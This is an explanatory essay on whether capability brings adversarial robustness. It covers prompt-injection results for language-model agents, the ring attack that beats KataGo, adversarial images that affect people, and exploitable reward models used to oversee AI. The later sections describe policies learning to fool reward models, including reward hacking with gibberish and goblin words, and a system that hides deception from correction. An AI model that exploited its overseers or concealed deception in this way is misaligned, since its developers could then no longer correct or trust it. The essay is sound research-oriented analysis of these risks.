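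Attack success rates per attempt understate how vulnerable a model is to a persistent attacker. In image research, a picture counts as a failure if any attack on it works. By that stricter standard, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all of them. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, so the participants had not run out of attacks that worked. However, the conditions favored the participants, who could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

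Capability explained little of the difference in robustness between models. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a difficult science test was −0.31, so more capable models were slightly more robust, but with 13 models this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training method matter more than its capability.

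A benchmark from October 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 40 realistic computing tasks and placed instructions from 56 attack scenarios in material the agents would read. They used a language model to judge whether each attack had influenced the agent's actions, and automatic checks to find concrete traces such as changed files.

| Model | Attack success, judged | Attack success, automatic checks | User's task completed despite the attack |
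|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% | 69.3% |

GPT-5 was far better at its tasks than the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, yet attacks on it succeeded three times as often. GPT-5 often treated the attacker's instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out along with the user's request. Across models, the correlation between attack success rates and scores on a general knowledge test was only −0.28. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest judged attack success rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness.

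These comparisons can make a weak model look robust when it just can't carry out the attacker's instructions, a problem that Howe and colleagues avoided. Some of GPT-5's apparent disadvantage may therefore come from its competence at following any instruction. The attacks were also largely the same for every model, whereas people in the competition could adapt theirs. Results also depend heavily on the setting. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful attacks on six combinations of model and commercial coding tool, only 22% still worked.

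One of the defences tested offers some support for the capability view. On a set of especially effective attacks, explicit warnings in the prompt cut the average attack success rate across five models from 58.2% to 14.3%. The models could evidently recognise many of the attacks but didn't guard against them by default. Part of the problem may be that their instructions weren't clear enough. However, an attacker who knew about the warnings might have found ways around them.

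Newer models sometimes resist attacks much better than older ones. The attacks collected from the competition succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the most capable model was also the most robust, with attacks succeeding 0.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% and 1.3% for the two smaller models. From these numbers alone, one might conclude that robustness is emerging.

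But developers deliberately train commercial models to resist attacks. Robustness that comes from training on examples of attacks, with the safe response as the target, does not count as emergent, because the training objective then includes an attacker. The organisers of the competition also give each company the successful attacks on its own models so that it can improve the models' robustness. A later model that resists similar attacks may have learned to do so from those examples.

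Targeted training could explain even the link between capability and robustness within a family. Howe and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each attacked example. So if a company gives all its models similar safety training, the largest should end up the most robust, even if size gives no advantage without that training. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare models of different capability before any training against attacks, as Howe and colleagues did with their classifiers. Neither the competition nor the October benchmark makes that comparison, and neither covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

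## Two tests of whether competence brings robustness: Go programs and human vision

Go programs and human vision are cleaner tests of the capability view than commercial language models. KataGo, which plays the board game Go, was already far stronger than any person when its developer began training it against an adversary, and people learn to see without training on altered pictures.

### How KataGo learns

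In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The player who holds more of the board at the end wins.

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced KataGo, which starts from random moves and learns only from games against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Training repeats four steps:

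1. Before each move, KataGo searches ahead. It follows a line of moves to a position it has not yet examined, evaluates that position with the network, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. Each such pass is a visit.
2. KataGo plays a move that the search favours, and continues until the game ends.
3. The training program adjusts the network to predict who won and which moves the search favoured.
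4. The improved network plays the next games.

At each point in a line, the search picks the move with the highest value of

V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

V is the average predicted result after the move, P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and n is the number of visits to this one. If N is 10,000 and n is 9, a move with a network probability of 20% gets a bonus of 2.2, while one with 0.1% gets only 0.011. So if the network misjudges a position, the search will also tend to neglect the moves that would correct the mistake.

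Unlike standard training of an image classifier, self-play already includes an opponent who is trying to win. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) notes that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) adds that an attacker in Go can only make legal moves, and that there is no basic trade-off between playing well on average and playing well against an attacker. So if competence brings robustness in any domain, it should do so in Go.

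But in self-play, KataGo's opponent is always a copy of itself, which shares its mistakes. This training improves its results against that copy, whereas robustness depends on how well it does against the hardest opponent anyone can find.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues searched for such an opponent by training a second program, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It started by playing randomly and faced increasingly strong versions of KataGo.

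The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against passing too early, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games. A new adversary trained against the patched program found a different weakness.

This second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, though Tseng and colleagues later estimated 10%. Yet the adversary ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 games on a public server, and a novice on the research team beat it. It therefore wins by exploiting a specific flaw in KataGo, not by being more skilled at Go.

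In a typical game, the adversary places a small group that looks dead inside KataGo's territory. KataGo surrounds it with stones that form a ring. The adversary then slowly encircles the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could easily save the ring with moves that a person with only a few months of experience might find, but it plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until about one move before the capture.

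People can use the same trick. A Go expert on the team learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone advantage, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. The KataGo versions and playing conditions differed, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how much the ring trick helps.

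### Why KataGo misjudges rings

KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count a group's liberties, the network could learn to pass running totals from stone to stone. If a stone receives a count of three from the east and has one liberty of its own, it passes four to the west.

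This works when the group branches like a tree. In a ring, passing the totals around can count the same liberties more than once, so a group with five liberties might appear to have ten and look safe. A correct method would have to track where each count came from, which is harder to learn. Wu estimated that large rings in danger arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the simple method is almost always good enough. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation is roughly right.

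Experiments with edited positions support at least the part about rings. Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing the colour of one stone, without affecting the best moves or which groups would survive. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and edited positions very differently. Wu found that the error also disappeared when a surrounding group did not link back to itself.

Other programs make the same mistake. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a novice should never beat either program. The team's expert also beat Leela Zero by hand, and Wu found that three other programs badly misjudged ring positions.

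### More search and three attempted repairs

Search lets a Go program check its own judgement, much as extended reasoning does for a language model. Search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer.

The researchers also took ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake with 1,600 search visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary trained against deeper search learned to set longer traps, raising the average number of moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture from 6.4 to 8.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

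Tseng and colleagues then tested three ways to repair the weakness, training new adversaries against each repaired program:

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's training compute, relative to the program's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
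| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

KataGo's developer made the first repair by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings already on the board, beginning in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but new ones exploited rings of other shapes. Another adversary, which used no ring, beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones that it could not win back under the rule against repeating positions.

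The second repair alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. Each new KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained against. But the final adversary beat the final KataGo in 59% of games at 4,096 visits. A separately trained adversary, using 5% as much computing power as the program it attacked, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the repair did make some attacks harder.

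The third repair tested Wu's suggestion that convolution causes the weakness. In a transformer, distant points on the board can exchange information directly, so counts need not pass from neighbour to neighbour. The researchers trained a transformer entirely on its own self-play games, and it still lost to ring attacks. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it without any adjustment. The attack's relative compute in the table is high because this program took little compute to train and the adversary had first learned to beat KataGo.

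Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays its equal may never explore such positions. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. On 24 of the adversary's games, the attack's estimated chance of success was 70% against a purely convolutional network and 24% against one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Architecture therefore seems to matter, but a network trained on human games was also vulnerable, so self-play cannot be the only cause. Rings in danger are rare in human games too, which may be why both kinds of training leave programs vulnerable. The 24% figure is probably too low, because nobody had trained an adversary against the mixed network.

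### Non-robust features or rare mistakes?

The faulty liberty count behind the ring attack roughly fits the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though the attack involves no imperceptible pattern. In ordinary games the count predicts well whether a group will survive, but an opponent can create positions in which it predicts the opposite of what happens. It also resembles the artificial "twins" that Nakkiran used to criticise that definition, because it agrees with a correct count on nearly all the positions in the training data and goes wrong elsewhere.

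The feature account's argument fits less well, because the faulty count is not the most accurate feature available. Replacing it with a correct one would improve the network's predictions in ordinary games, but only slightly. Suppose one position in a thousand contains a ring in danger, and the network gives the eventual winner of such positions a 1% chance. Each has a cross-entropy loss of 4.6, but together they add less than 0.005 to the average loss. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to correct the mistake, while an attacker can create such a position in almost every game.

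Go therefore supports the pessimistic forecast but not the feature account's explanation for it. The weakness is a defect in the model, and training on more ring positions reduces it. But the defect persisted through an enormous amount of self-play, and fixing the known examples did not fix the variants. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, though that robustness would not have emerged on its own.

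Defenders of the capability view can reasonably reply that KataGo is strong but narrow. A novice sees that the ring is surrounded because people have a general concept of being surrounded, and a more general system might have one too. But defenders who make this reply have to give up playing strength as the relevant measure of capability. By the same reasoning, high benchmark accuracy would not be evidence of robustness either.

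Tseng and colleagues call a system "human-robust" if nobody could substantially and reliably improve its results by handing certain decisions to a person of ordinary skill. None of the Go programs they tested meets this standard, because an amateur can defend against the attacks almost every time. They think image classifiers probably fail it too, since researchers suspect that small changes to a picture have little effect on people, a suspicion that can be tested.

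### Image changes that affect people

Researchers cannot compute gradients for a human brain, so they test people on adversarial examples made for neural networks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues made adversarial examples using networks whose weights they knew, and adapted the method to match the first stages of human vision. They then asked people to classify the pictures under time pressure. Adversarial examples that transferred strongly between networks also influenced people's answers.

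The time limit matters because it gives people less chance to check a first impression. Some of people's usual robustness may come from looking longer, just as KataGo plays ring positions better with more search.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) followed this up in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They reported that the kind of change that makes a network confidently label an elephant as a clock also influences people, though a person might dismiss it as a harmless flaw in the image.

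An alteration can have a real effect on people's answers that is still far too small to count as fooling them. Suppose people choose between two labels, and the alteration raises the share who pick the attacker's label from 50% to 55%. With 2,000 answers, that increase is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. But attacks on ordinary networks leave almost no correct answers. A 5-point shift in people's answers would show that people and networks are both somewhat sensitive to the same patterns, but not that they are equally vulnerable.

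Researchers also dispute whether people and networks interpret adversarial images alike. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can often predict which label a machine will give, for images ranging from television static to natural photographs. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses, because people had only a few labels to choose from and cues such as colour could point to the machine's choice. Agreement fell close to chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images, the available labels, the attack method and the network's training data. People can also predict a machine's label without seeing the object that way, so these results have little bearing on whether small changes alter human perception.

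Using robust networks to design the changes produced stronger effects. Gaziv and colleagues (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, started from the observation that attacks on adversarially trained networks, unlike those on ordinary networks, seem meaningful to people. They used robust networks to find changes within a limit that researchers had presumed too small to affect people. Some of these changes strongly disrupted people's ability to recognise the object, and others made people see a category the team had chosen.

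This weakens the claim that human vision is stable under every small change. It also complicates the usual definition of an adversarial example, which relies on people to decide the correct label. If a small change makes people see a different object, a network that gives the new label may not be wrong.

### Why people seem robust

People may be robust because they rely on robust features. The work of Gaziv and colleagues supports this, since a robust network would be a poor guide to human perception if it used very different features. If this is the main reason, human vision shows that a system can recognise objects well using mostly robust features, but not that standard training would find them. The feature account predicts that machines will remain vulnerable until their training favours robust features, as adversarial training does.

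The difference might instead come from how people learn. Children move around, handle objects and see them from changing angles, rather than learning from millions of still pictures with one label each. If this kind of experience produces robustness without an attacker, machines that learn in a similar way might become robust too, and the capability view would be right about them. There is little sign of this so far. The networks that Li and colleagues trained mostly without labels were not robust, but they learned from still pictures, which leaves the possibility open.

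People may also seem robust mainly because they are hard to attack. An attacker can query a network millions of times and follow its gradient exactly, but can show a person only a limited number of pictures and has to design them using an imperfect substitute for that person's vision. The effects that Gaziv and colleagues found with a better substitute suggest that this difficulty explains at least part of the difference. Substitutes may continue to improve. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports using limited data on people's responses to align networks with how judgements vary from person to person.

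If human vision seemed robust only because it is hard to attack, it would not show that a competent system can be robust, and the capability view would lose its best example. Machines would stay vulnerable to anyone with enough access. Hiding a model's weights would protect it less than people are protected, because attackers can train a similar network and transfer attacks from it to the hidden model.

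KataGo shows that a system with no known attacks can still be vulnerable. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring weakness before they trained a program to search for weaknesses. No one can run a comparable search against a human brain, so we don't know how robust humans are to the strongest possible attack. People do clearly withstand the changes to images that make ordinary networks fail.

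## What the dispute means for using AI systems to oversee others

Developers often use one AI model to train or check another, because people cannot read everything a model writes. If the overseeing model can be fooled as easily as an image classifier, the model it oversees may learn to fool it. AI safety researchers therefore want to know whether general progress in AI will make models robust.

The most common overseer is a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which answer in each pair they prefer. The developer then trains a language model, called the policy, to write answers that get high scores.

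### How optimisation acts as an attacker

A reward model usually turns two scores into the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b:

1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, the predicted probability that a person will choose it is 88%. Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and people's choices. This is standard training, because the loss measures only how well the scores fit people's choices between ordinary answers.

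The next stage searches for answers with high scores:

maximise E [ r(x, y) ] subject to KL(policy, starting model) ≤ K

Here x is a prompt and y is the policy's answer. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, so the limit K plays much the same role as the perturbation budget ε. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, whether the answers are better or the reward model scores them wrongly, so the policy can learn to fool the reward model even if nobody intends it to.

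Searching for high-scoring answers turns rare scoring mistakes into common ones. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 triggers a scoring mistake that puts it above every good answer. Someone who checks a single answer at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the mistake, but best-of-1,000 picks such an answer 63% of the time.

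### A reward signal that favoured goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless real case. OpenAI used a reward signal to encourage the playful style of ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later audited, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without those words, so reinforcement learning made the words more common. Nerdy answers were 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

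OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but during training goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality. Many examples containing the words also appeared in the training data of a later model, GPT-5.5.

A likely explanation is that creature words often appear in playful writing, so they predict the style the signal was meant to reward. But a policy can add the word "goblin" without making its writing more playful, so the word resembles a useful, non-robust feature. OpenAI doesn't describe how it built the signal, so the comparison with a trained reward model is approximate.

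### Measuring how far a score can be trusted

Measuring this effect requires knowing the true quality of each answer, and collecting enough human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

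As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the true score followed

true score = d (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting model scores zero. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the true score would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and return to zero when d is 5. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with log d in place of the second d.

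Larger reward models had a lower β, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a smooth improvement in robustness. Halving β with α fixed would double the highest true score. Nobody had trained these models against attacks, so this result supports the capability view. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more, though Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes. They also warn that the pattern may break down once policies are capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

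### The argument that overseers will remain exploitable

Gleave and McLean (2023) wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that the safety community "has often assumed" that robustness will come naturally as systems become more capable and general. They thought it unsafe to rely on this assumption. To their knowledge, no machine learning system solving a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack, and even the superhuman Go program KataGo had lost to one.

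They divide alignment methods into a main system, which acts in the world, and a helper that trains or checks it. The danger depends on whether the main system can exploit the helper and whether its training rewards it for doing so. They gave these subjective ratings:

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
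| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work that is too difficult for them, for example by having two models debate it. If a system is trained on the AI helper's verdicts, training rewards it for any error by the helper that raises its score. Imitation learning instead trains a system to copy human examples, so the system gains little by fooling a helper, but it reaches only about human performance. Iterated distillation and amplification starts with such an imitator, lets it consult copies of itself, and trains a new model to reproduce the results. The copies have reason to avoid asking each other questions that would make them fail, but one copy's bad answer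 could still spread to the rest.

Auditing tools inspect a finished system, so they create less pressure. Some pressure returns if a developer changes the training after each failed check, because this may select a system whose flaws the checks miss.

Gleave and McLean also estimated when adversarial robustness would be solved, relative to the arrival of AI powerful enough to transform the economy:

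- **Before transformative AI: 20%.** Someone might find a better algorithm, or robustness might improve gradually along with capability.
- **After transformative AI: 45%.** Companies would have more money at stake, and AI could do much of the research. They compare this with cryptography, where designers and code-breakers were evenly matched for decades before ciphers appeared that nobody has broken in practice.
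- **Never: 35%.** Progress in machine learning tends to help attackers as well as defenders, and people can still be manipulated despite their intelligence.

They used "solved" to mean only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. An AI that others could always trick into giving up 10% more in a trade would still meet this standard. Even by this low standard, the estimates imply an 80% chance that developers will train the first transformative systems with exploitable helpers.

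These judgements date from March 2023, and some of the evidence behind them has changed. They relied partly on an apparent trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but the accuracy gap between robust and standard image classifiers has since narrowed. Howe and colleagues have also measured how robustness changes with scale in language models, as was recommended in 2023. They found that increasing model size clearly improved robustness only with adversarial training, and in 2024 Gleave was still unsure that scale would be enough.

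### Can fresh human feedback keep up?

Critics of this argument accept that any fixed reward model can be exploited, but point out that developers can keep updating it. When the policy finds an exploit, people who rate a sample of its answers mark the bad ones down, and the developer updates the reward model and continues training. The reward model only has to be right about answers the current policy is likely to write, rather than about every possible text. On this view, poor robustness only means that training needs more human feedback. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so the problem should shrink as models grow.

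A formula from Gao and colleagues supports part of this reply. If a developer splits the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each, the predicted gain in true score is

β × d × log k

Going from one round to ten therefore helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. The prediction assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances covered in each round add up. They had not tested it.

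How much feedback would be enough? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a limit on what a policy can gain from M comparisons:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min { K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If 2pM is 1,000, no policy can gain more than 3.7σ, however hard it optimises. If 2pM is a million, the limit is 5.3σ. A thousand times more comparisons therefore raises the limit by only 41%.

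In this model, comparing two answers gives no information about the quality of any others, whereas a real reward model can generalise. Aouad and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. At all three sizes, the best true score grew roughly in line with √log M. For the smallest model, a √log M curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a √M curve. A log M curve fitted the smallest model almost as well, but it would also mean slow growth.

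Larger reward models may still get more from the same number of comparisons, but returns diminished at every size tested. The experiment does not fully test the critics' reply, because all the comparisons came from the starting model. The reply depends on people judging exploits that the policy has just found, and those judgements may be much more informative.

The reply also depends on people recognising exploits. Gleave and McLean mention a robot hand that learned to look as if it had grasped an object without doing so. Scalable oversight is meant for work that people cannot judge unaided, which is where human correction is least reliable. Corrections may also fail to generalise, as happened when KataGo was trained on ring positions.

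Even an obvious exploit can take months to correct. OpenAI first clearly saw the goblin habit in November 2025, but started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. The habit did no harm, which fits the critics' view that such failures mostly make a product worse. It is conjecture, but an exploit could be more serious in a more capable system if training rewarded deception for months before anyone noticed. Later corrections might then teach the system to hide the deception instead of dropping it.

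Some developers train the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, so removing the reward model did not prevent overoptimization. Correcting for a preference for long answers did not help either, and may have made it worse.

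### Ironing out the "squiggles"

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024) connects adversarial examples to an older disagreement about alignment. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that functions learned by gradient descent would contain "weird squiggles", unusual inputs on which the functions depart from what people intended. He expected powerful systems to be able to find these inputs, and did not expect any feasible amount of computing power to remove them. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, also did not expect standard training to be enough, but he thought adversarial training would probably work given a large enough network and enough data.

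Davis describes an experiment that shows why ordinary testing can miss such errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point was on. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on ten million new ones. But its decision boundary was an ellipsoid that, along most of its axes, passed inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one, so the network had to misclassify some points. A reward model could likewise score almost every ordinary answer correctly and still fail when a policy searches for high scores.

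Davis was cautiously optimistic about removing the squiggles, because changes that fool adversarially trained image networks often look meaningful to people. That supports Christiano's prediction for images. A commenter on the essay objected that adversarial training only treats symptoms, and that nobody knows how to apply it to human values. Adversarial training requires a defined set of attacks and a correct label for each altered input, and a powerful AI system is not limited to the attacks in that set.

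Nicholas Carlini, quoted by Willison (2024), drew a less hopeful comparison between aligning language models and defending image classifiers. A language model may refuse a harmful request and then comply when someone rephrases it. Image researchers struggled to produce effective defences even though they could easily find the failures and had a much simpler goal, to keep the original label. If the comparison holds, alignment is the harder problem, because there is no agreed label to preserve.

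### What carries over to reward models

Much of the feature account's argument applies to reward models. Their loss depends on how well a feature predicts people's choices, not on how easily a policy can fake it. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

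The perturbation budget has no close equivalent for written answers. Changing every pixel of an image by up to 8/255 almost never changes the correct label, but changing a few words can make an answer better or worse. KL divergence is a poor substitute because it measures how likely an answer is, not whether its quality has changed. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling did for a similar improvement.

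Ordinary policy training is also a weaker attack than PGD. It usually uses only the reward model's scores, not its gradients, and it starts from a model that writes fluent text. Many developers also penalize the policy for moving too far from that starting model.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed the penalty and searched for meaningless text that scored highly, again using only the scores. They attacked two reward models, one of which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a test of how well such models predict preferences. The table gives average scores.

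| Text | Top-ranked model, based on Llama | Model based on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random gibberish | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Optimised gibberish, first version | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Optimised gibberish, second version | 43.8 | 14.8 |

The top-ranked model scored all 800 texts from the second version higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, so it was not robust despite leading a benchmark. Random gibberish scored low, so a test with random inputs would have missed the problem.

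These failures look more like defects than useful features of the data, since repeated scraps of code and foreign words are unlikely to predict good answers. In the first version, the average score stayed below GPT-5's until the last eighth of the text, then jumped from about 7 to above 30. Testing the same gibberish on separately trained reward models would help distinguish the two explanations. In practice, people would reject such text at once, and a KL penalty would make a policy unlikely to produce it, but a plausible wrong answer could get past both safeguards.

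Adversarial training helps reward models, but only partly. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, combined several kinds in one reward model. They then took answers that people had rejected and edited them until they scored higher than the preferred ones, trying up to 256 edited versions at each of 512 steps.

| Measure | Standard training | Combined adversarial training |
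|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on human preferences | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| Successful attacks: simple typing and word changes | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Successful attacks: word changes guided by gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Successful attacks: plausible word substitutions | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Average steps needed for plausible substitutions | 49 | 83 |

The gain in robustness barely reduced accuracy, so the "robustness tax" that Gleave and McLean saw in image classifiers was very small here. But most attacks still succeeded. Training against one type of attack also did little to protect against some others, which is a problem for an overseer that has to withstand exploits nobody has thought of yet.

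Tamber and colleagues also used the more robust reward models to train policies. These policies stayed closer to their starting model. At the stronger KL penalty, another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged their answers better 46% of the time, compared with 39% or 40% for policies trained with the standard reward model. An answer that exploited both the reward model and the judge would have counted as an improvement.
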